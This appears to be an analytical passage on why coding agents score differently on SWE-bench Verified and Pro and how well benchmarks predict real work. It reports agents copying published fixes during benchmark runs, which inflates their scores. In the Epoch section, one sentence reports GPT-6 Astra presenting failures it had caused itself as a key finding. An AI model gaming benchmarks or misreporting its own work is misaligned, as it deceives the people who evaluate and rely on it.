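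Both calculations probably overstate the effect of strict tests, because some of Pro's broken tasks are too easy and Verified also has strict tests. If every task that Aggarwal and Hu flagged were impossible on both benchmarks, an agent that scored 70% on Verified would be solving 91% of the tasks they didn't flag there. If it solved Pro's unflagged tasks at the same rate, it would score 59% on Pro, which is 11 points lower but still far above the 36.3% that GPT-5 scored with looser limits.

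## How much do the scaffold, the limits and looked-up answers change the score?

GPT-5's scores of 74.9% on Verified and 23.3% on Pro came from different set-ups. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports the Verified score from OpenAI's own run. The Pro score came from SWE-agent, with the same default instructions as every other model.

OpenAI had used a scaffold called Agentless, according to the team behind the original benchmark (SWE-bench, 2025). Agentless takes the model through fixed stages (finding the code, writing patches, writing tests) instead of letting it choose each step. Deng and colleagues also tried Agentless on SWE-bench Pro, but stopped using it because it had difficulty editing several files. Using the same scaffold for both benchmarks can therefore still favour one of them.

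GPT-5 scored ten points lower on Verified in a plainer set-up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, lists it at 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. That run used medium reasoning effort, so the scaffold alone may not explain the difference.

### Fifty turns and two dollars

On Pro, the limits on each run affected scores more than anything else in the set-up. The first version of the paper by Deng and colleagues gave a limit of 200 turns (a turn is one model reply and the action that follows), but the revised version confirms the tighter limits that Scale AI had disclosed. The table compares the original scores with those from later runs in the same scaffold.

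| Model | 50 turns, $2 | 250 turns, no cost cap | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 36.3%, later 41.8% | 10.4 to 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 25.1 |

GPT-5's score rose from 23.3% to 36.3% with looser limits and a change from medium to high reasoning effort. Under the tight limits, the higher effort added only 2.6 points, so most of the rise came from the looser limits.

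GPT-5 has two scores with loose limits. Deng and colleagues first published 36.3% as an initial result, and their leaderboard now shows 41.8%. The stated limits are the same, and the gap of more than five points is too large to be luck alone, so some other detail of the run probably changed.

The limits also changed the ranking. GPT-5 at high effort led Claude Sonnet 4 by eight points under the tight limits and had no lead under the loose ones. A dollar cap is especially uneven because it allows fewer steps for a more expensive model.

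### Runs that ended without a patch

In the revised paper, 394 of GPT-5's 541 failed runs at high effort (72.8%) ended without a submitted patch, compared with 63% in the first version. The GPT-5 judge attributed 380 of these 394 failures to incorrect tool use.

That label may be misleading, because the judge could sort an unsubmitted run into only three groups: tool use, too much text, or getting stuck in a loop. None fits a run that was going well when it reached its 50th turn. The scaffold's tools stayed the same in the later runs, yet GPT-5 gained at least ten points.

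GPT-5's 541 classified failures nearly match the 542 tasks it left unsolved. But Claude Opus 4.1 has 689 classified failures for about 565 unsolved tasks, and GPT-4o has 789, which is more than the total number of tasks in the benchmark, so it isn't clear what totals their percentages are based on.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, separate failing a task from failing to complete a valid run. If only completed runs can succeed, then:

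pass rate = share of runs completed × pass rate among completed runs

GPT-5 solved 189 of 731 tasks, for a score of 25.9%, and submitted patches that failed on another 147. It therefore completed 336 runs, or 46%, and passed 56% of those. If it had completed every run and passed at the same rate, it would have scored 56%. The tasks it didn't finish were probably harder, and its actual score with looser limits was about 36% to 42%.

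Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, submitted a patch in about three-quarters of its failed runs, so the same calculation raises its score only from 22.7% to about 28%. The tight budget may still have led it to submit some patches before testing them enough. Deng and colleagues ran it without extended thinking, as Anthropic had on Verified.

### The same scaffold on both benchmarks

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division ran many models on both benchmarks in a single scaffold. They gave each model five attempts at every task, with up to 500 steps per attempt and no internet access. For Claude Sonnet 4, the instructions for the two benchmarks differed only in whether they mentioned Python.

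*Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports Claude Sonnet 4's scores on both benchmarks in two other scaffolds. Confucius is a more elaborate scaffold that compresses old text and keeps notes. The top row of the table shows the kind of comparison people made in September 2025.

| Scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's on Verified, SWE-agent with tight limits on Pro | 72.7% | 17.6% | 55.1 |
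| SWE-agent, loose limits on Pro | 66.6% | 42.7% | 23.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues' scaffold | 72.0% | 44.3% | 27.7 |
| Confucius | 74.6% | 45.5% | 29.1 |

Matching the set-ups removes 26 to 31 points of the 55-point gap. Most of that reduction comes from the limits. Once Claude Sonnet 4 had enough turns, its scores on Pro in the three scaffolds were within three points of each other.

This is the best available estimate of how much the set-up contributed to the original drop, but it covers only one model. For GPT-5, the gap shrinks from about 52 points to 23 when 65.0% replaces 74.9% on Verified and 41.8% replaces 23.3% on Pro. The two replacement scores still come from different scaffolds and levels of effort, so the result agrees only roughly with the one for Claude Sonnet 4.

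### Do developers' own scaffolds help?

Developers often report higher scores than outsiders get with a common scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tests this on Pro's public set. It compares scores from Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, with scores from OpenAI's Codex and the scores OpenAI published.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | OpenAI's figure |
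|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Codex raised the scores of the two small models by 12 to 15 points and that of the large one by about four. For the older GPT-5, CAIS found a gap of 25 points between the scaffolds. Claude models did not benefit in this way from their developer's set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% Anthropic reported, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in both set-ups.

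Scaffolds affect scores partly because models learn to use particular tools in training. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT models tend to edit files with a patch command in a specific format. Grok 4.2 did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing, but better with a separate tool for each. A scaffold can also make unintended changes, such as replacing every match for a function call when the model was trying to replace only one.

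Better feedback can prevent such mistakes. When an edit fails, Confucius shows the agent the closest matching text and how it differs from what the agent typed. On 100 Pro tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44% with simple tools and 51% with the improved ones. On the full public set, it scored 43.6% in SWE-agent and 52.7% in Confucius. Stronger models gained less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.3 points higher in Confucius than in Anthropic's scaffold, and GPT-5.2 scored 3 points higher than in OpenAI's.

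Leaderboard scores can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 scores 29.9% on Deng and colleagues' public board, but OpenAI reported 56.0% and Gupta and colleagues measured 56.5%. The 50-turn cap on some of the board's runs could explain a gap this large.

Model developers' own scaffolds no longer have a clear advantage with the newest models. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tests agents on software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. In their developers' scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% and Claude Opus 5 69.8%. The benchmark has only 53 tasks, so both drops could be due to chance.

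*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in Codex, OpenHands and Pi on 58 chains of connected requests. None of the 12 model-scaffold pairings did clearly better than the same model in mini-SWE-agent, and five did clearly worse. But *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found substantial differences between scaffolds when it ran three models, including GLM 5.1 and a small Qwen model, in seven of them. Scaffolds seem to matter more for weaker models, and a simple one is often enough for the strongest.

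### Three models in three scaffolds

The most controlled comparison uses the repaired version of Pro. Dan and colleagues ran three open models on all 642 tasks with the scaffolds mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each run had a time limit of 50 minutes but no limit on steps or cost.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
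|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

(Dan and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.)

In the same study, the task accounts for 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Almost all of the remaining 65% is variation between runs on the same task.

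The choice of scaffold can still matter to a score, even though it explains only 0.3% of the variance. The three models average 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode, a three-point difference that would count as important on many leaderboards. Shares of variance look small because the result of a single attempt at a single task is so unpredictable. If models scored 25% in one scaffold and 50% in another, the choice of scaffold would still explain only about 7% of the variance.

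The 65% isn't all luck either. Each combination of model and scaffold had one counted attempt per task, so tasks that happen to suit one combination also add to the 65%. Repeated runs give a better idea of how much luck matters. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 44.3% of Pro's tasks on one attempt and 51.1% on at least one of two. This implies that two runs disagree on about 14% of the tasks, and that luck alone can move the score of one full run by about two points in either direction.

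Small gains on a leaderboard can be due to chance. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reports 45.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best score at the time, against 43.6% for the same model in SWE-agent, but two runs of the same scaffold could differ by those 2.2 points.

The small differences between scaffolds for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are compatible with the large ones of 2025. Both models solve nearly every task, so no scaffold can add much. Inkling had more room to improve, and it failed almost twice as often in Pi as in OpenCode. The 2025 runs also had tight caps on turns and cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with almost the same score. Under a cost cap, mini-SWE-agent would reach the limit much sooner, so a scaffold that makes little difference in an uncapped run could lower the score a lot in a capped one.

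The 50-minute limit had little effect by comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached it in 78 runs, but 65 of those still passed with the patch written by then, so more time could have added at most 13 tasks, or two points. Limits had a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, where Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that had kept timing out.

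### Answers found during the run

Looser limits and better tools can also help an agent find answers it was not meant to see. The developers' fixes for Pro's public tasks are online, and some agents found them during their runs. Blocking access to the fixes prevents this, but it does not remove answers that a model memorised in training.

Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied published fixes on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked access to the fixes, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark, so copying may have added 15.6 percentage points to the model's score.

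Bad luck could explain a few of the 114, since a model doesn't solve the same tasks every time. The repeated runs by Gupta and colleagues imply that Claude Opus 5 would fail about 4% of the tasks it solves once if it tried them again. At that rate, luck would explain about 14 of the 114. Some of the others may be tasks on which a faulty test rejected the model's own correct solution, since the published fix passes every hidden test, even an unfair one. On the 237, the model had copied an answer it could have worked out itself.

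The effect of looked-up answers on the score differs greatly from model to model. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of the benchmark, in which blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. If that model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by 23 points. By contrast, only 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites when the network was open, so looking up answers there could have added at most five points to its score.

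An agent may not need the internet to look up answers. Gupta and colleagues found that agents could access some of the developers' later fixes in Pro's public test environments, so they removed them and ran the models again. The last column of the table gives the gap between Verified and the cleaned version of Pro.

| Model | Verified | Pro as released | Pro with fixes removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
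| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% | 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.5% | 54.6% | 53.7% | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 50.6% | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 59.9% | 56.6% | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 72.4% | 57.8% | 43.4% | 29.0 |

Most models lost less than a point, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost seven and Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about three points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the released version, but three points lower on the cleaned one.

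Looked-up answers therefore can't explain the low scores on Pro, because they raise scores there and make the gap look smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 lost only 0.2 points when it could no longer look up the fixes, so looked-up answers probably had little effect on the 2025 comparison. They may also have raised some scores on the older SWE-bench, since users found the same weakness there before anyone found it in Pro.

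Looked-up answers also make memorised solutions harder to detect. Some screens, such as Anthropic's, compare an agent's patch with the reference patch, but a close match could mean either that the model remembered the fix or that it had just read it. Only a record of the run, or a second run without access to the answer, can show which happened.

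## Which explanations predict how reliable agents are in real work?

The causes of a change in benchmark scores predict different things about real work, because a score can change without the agent becoming more or less useful. When a benchmark's tests reject a correct patch, the agent's score falls even though the patch would work for a developer. An agent can also score higher by remembering a fix, which doesn't help a company with a new bug.

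| Cause | Prediction for real work |
|---|---|
| Memorised or looked-up solutions | Agents do worse on new problems than on old public ones |
| Familiar repositories | Agents do worse on private code |
| Longer tasks | Agents manage small changes but fail on big jobs |
| Incomplete descriptions | Users have to correct and repeat their requests |
| Strict tests (false negatives) | Agents do better than their scores suggest |
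| Weak tests (false positives) | Patches that pass the tests still need fixing |
| Tight limits on runs | Agents do better when users let them work for longer |

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

The most direct check keeps the benchmark's tasks and changes only how the patches are judged. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. About nine in ten had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

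The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or asked for changes and gave their main reason. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches without identifying them as such. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so acceptance depends a good deal on the reviewer. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with accepted patches on 34% of the tasks would score 50%.

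Averaged over the five models, acceptance was 24.2 points below the automated grade on this adjusted scale and 34.9 points below it without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and had a patch accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers thus accepted about two in five of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human ones.

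METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's standards. In the first two cases, the hidden tests gave a false positive. Poor quality is a separate problem, since a correct patch can still be hard to maintain, and none of the causes in the table covers it.

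The reasons patches were rejected differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in that area than Anthropic's models.

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the hidden tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. On Verified, valid patches seem to fail the tests too rarely for agents to be much more useful than their scores suggest. But with only 27 issues, the true share with a valid failed patch could plausibly be as high as 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random.

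METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks that better instructions could resolve many complaints about quality.

Other features of the study could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the gap look too large. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model dates from September 2025.

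### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, whereas projects on GitHub decide whether to actually use an agent's code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them, but the rate would be 51% without OpenAI's Codex, which wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests. In the same data, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) finds merge rates of 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot.

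These rates are a poor basis for ranking the agents. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came within an hour, compared with nine hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. Many Codex users may simply have merged changes they had requested themselves. Copilot also had more pull requests still open, which count as unmerged.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) finds that developers accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones. They merged 54.9% of the accepted agent pull requests as first submitted, and how often accepted pull requests needed revision did not differ significantly between the two groups.

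The agents did much better here than with METR's maintainers, who accepted AI patches little more than half as often as human ones. One likely reason is that developers who use Claude Code pick suitable tasks, correct the agent and discard bad results before opening a pull request, while METR's agents had no such help. If this is the main reason, the GitHub rates measure how well people and agents work together, and METR's rate is closer to what an agent achieves alone.

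Merge rates also depend on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Acceptance varied more with a project's past merge rate than with any measured property of the fix.

Popular projects seem to be stricter. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers repositories with at least 500 stars, which merged 61% of the agent pull requests they decided on. The rate is 77% in the larger collection of 33,596 pull requests.

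Review has become less thorough as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. A rising merge rate could therefore come from better code or from less careful checking.

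### Does faster coding produce more software?

Another way to measure usefulness is to time developers with and without AI. In METR's first randomised trial, run in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Models at the time already solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

A later trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, points towards a speedup. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result excludes a slowdown.

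METR considers the new data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. As METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to measure. METR believes the true speedup in early 2026 was probably larger than in early 2025.

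A much longer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had ordered engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 to 44.3.

Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at roughly 14% to 18%, though the higher estimate could be due to chance. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the gain.

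The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality. These reverts still rose by about 40% per developer, but total output rose faster. Reverts also don't reflect undiscovered bugs or code that is hard to maintain.

Over the same period, the share of the company's pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. With fewer people looking for mistakes, the revert rate could stay low even if the code had got worse.

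The amount of finished software also doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

| What developers produced | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
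| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

They explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with the rest and decide whether to release it. Their estimate for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another, is only 0.25. Suppose a stage of the work depends equally on code (c) and human effort (h), both of which start at 1. With this elasticity:

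output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the general point holds for any weights. Even if an agent solved every benchmark task, releases would still grow far less than code. None of the seven causes of benchmark gaps predicts this difference.

### Freelance projects and research work

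The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole projects instead of single changes. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. The projects include web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, 3D design and video. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

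Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* reported that the best agent reached 2.5% at launch in October 2025, which is six of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports 41.3%, or 99 projects, for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

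Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better scaffolds rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds in the round in which Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

Agents often fail these projects because of one detail. Sehwag, a researcher on the index, gave the example of an attractive window design that no client would pay for because its dimensions were wrong. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Sehwag said that agents could finish parts of the projects but mostly could not complete whole ones reliably. This fits the prediction that agents succeed less often on bigger jobs, although the index was not designed to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

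Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. A first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

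Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so a score of 65% does not mean that an agent finished 65% of the tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. They dropped one task, basic chart-making, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has since partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

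*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard on any task in a second round in November, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking an agent to check its own results may not catch these faults.

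### Succeeding every time

A pass rate is an average, but someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know whether it will succeed every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

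If an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task tries it five times, it has a 33% chance of succeeding every time (0.8⁵) and a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. To have a 90% chance of succeeding all five times, it would need a success rate of about 98% per attempt.

Agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in consistency, which pass^k measures as the chance of solving a task in all k trials, averaged over a benchmark's tasks. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance on every task, while agent B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an 80% pass rate, but pass^5 is 33% for A and 80% for B. Agent B is safer for a job that runs unattended every night, because one trial shows whether it can do the job. Agent A is more useful when results are easy to check accurately, because the user can let it try again until it succeeds.

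Real agents fall between these extremes. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the open model GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios, all with the same setup. The agent passed 15 scenarios in every run (a pass^5 of 47%) and 31 in at least one run (a pass@5 of 97%), so its results were mixed on 16. The overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. An agent's average score can therefore be stable while its results on individual tasks vary widely.

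Raghavendra and colleagues gave agents three attempts at each of the harder tasks of SWE Atlas. Agents solved only a third to a half as many tasks all three times as they solved at least once. An agent that solved 60% of the tasks at least once would thus solve only 20% to 30% of them all three times.

Setting a model to choose its most likely next word doesn't remove the variation between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) used this setting for two equivalent runs on 980 web development tasks, and 113 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run but failed in the other. In one project, the pass rate fell from 30% to zero.

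Estimates of pass^k from a few runs can be misleading. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the standard formula, which divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, the formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if each user has an 80% chance of success, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is correct on average over many experiments, because an agent with an 80% success rate will sometimes succeed in nine or ten of the ten runs and get a much higher estimate. A single experiment with ten runs is too small to give a reliable estimate for k = 8.

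Variation between runs also limits what a leaderboard can show. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at Verified tasks and found that the score of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which cites the same work, reports that it takes about nine full runs to detect a true gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one point.

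Newer models may be more consistent from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports three runs each of several models on 32 web applications. The standard deviation of the average grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the GLM-5.1 results show that a model's average can be steady while its results on individual applications vary.

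*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures, separately from success, whether an agent's steps and costs stay similar from run to run. A company that has to audit an agent's actions or plan a budget may care about this consistency as much as about the pass rate.

Repeated runs could help identify why an agent fails a task. If a test requires a name the agent couldn't guess, nearly every run should fail, while a small risk of error at each step of a long task should make some runs fail at random. This is plausible, but the studies above don't sort unstable tasks by cause, so they can't confirm it.

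### Do higher scores predict better work?

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict results outside the benchmark. METR's maintainer study allows a small test of this because it reports both for the same five models. The table gives the number of patches that passed the hidden tests and METR's estimates of each model's 50% time horizon, based first on the tests and then on the maintainers' judgments.

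| Model | Patches that passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The model with the highest benchmark score also did best when maintainers judged the work. But GPT-5 passed twice as many tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two had the same time horizon based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because most Verified tasks are of similar length. It regards only the large difference between benchmark and maintainer results as well established.

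The Remote Labor Index also ranks some models in the same order as SWE-Bench Pro. On Pro's public set, the developer reported 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Their automation rates on the Remote Labor Index were 8.3%, 15.8% and about 21%. Models with higher Pro scores did better on freelance work, but the scores did not show how much of that work they could do. The matching order may only reflect general improvement, since all three models come from one developer and later models tend to be better at everything.

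Epoch's October and November results conflict on whether its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, predicts performance on its work tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close on the index and tied on the work tasks. In November, their successors were again roughly level on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%.

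A combined index can hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. This difference can't fully explain the November gap, since the two models tied on the October work tasks. Epoch's sample is also small. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points.

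Outside coding, a comparison by Mercor, which supplies data for AI training, shows how badly public scores can rank models. Mercor extended GDPval, a benchmark of office work, with private tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

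Claude Fable 5 came last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The rank correlation between public and private scores is −0.2, so the public scores did not usefully predict the private ranking for these models. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain this, but so could a difference in the mix of tasks. Mercor also sells such data. It seems to list only the top models on its own version, and leaving out weaker models tends to lower a correlation.

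Five models are too few for any of these comparisons to be conclusive. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 before chance is an unlikely explanation. A company with many developers could get stronger evidence by assigning models to jobs at random and recording how often people accept the work and how long they spend fixing it. It could then check which of Verified, Pro or a private benchmark best predicts those results.

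### Which causes fit the evidence from use

Weak tests are the explanation with the most direct support. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, because the patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Both grades were for the same patches, so the difference can only come from how they were graded. A developer who relied only on the tests would have merged these faulty patches.

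The evidence on length is less direct. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files and fail more automatic checks. But the difference in size was slight, and reviewers may be reluctant to accept large changes from anyone. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds that documentation changes are accepted more often than new features and bug fixes, but difficulty could explain this as much as length.

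The length of a change may also matter less in daily work than on Pro. At the company that He and colleagues studied, more than half of the pull requests in April 2026 were smaller than Pro's average fix of 107 lines. An agent that fails on large changes can still be useful there if developers split their work into small ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents work better in code that resembles their training data. The company's developers produced much more with AI, although the models almost certainly didn't see its private code in training, so agents can't be useful only in repositories they were trained on. Within the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The gain may be larger in newer repositories because their more modern technology resembles the public code that models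 learn from, or because their code is tidier.

In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down in established open-source projects, the kind of code that models should know best. This result doesn't clearly contradict the familiarity explanation, because the developers also knew those projects very well and so had less to gain from help. Neither study compares the same agent on similar jobs in public and private code.

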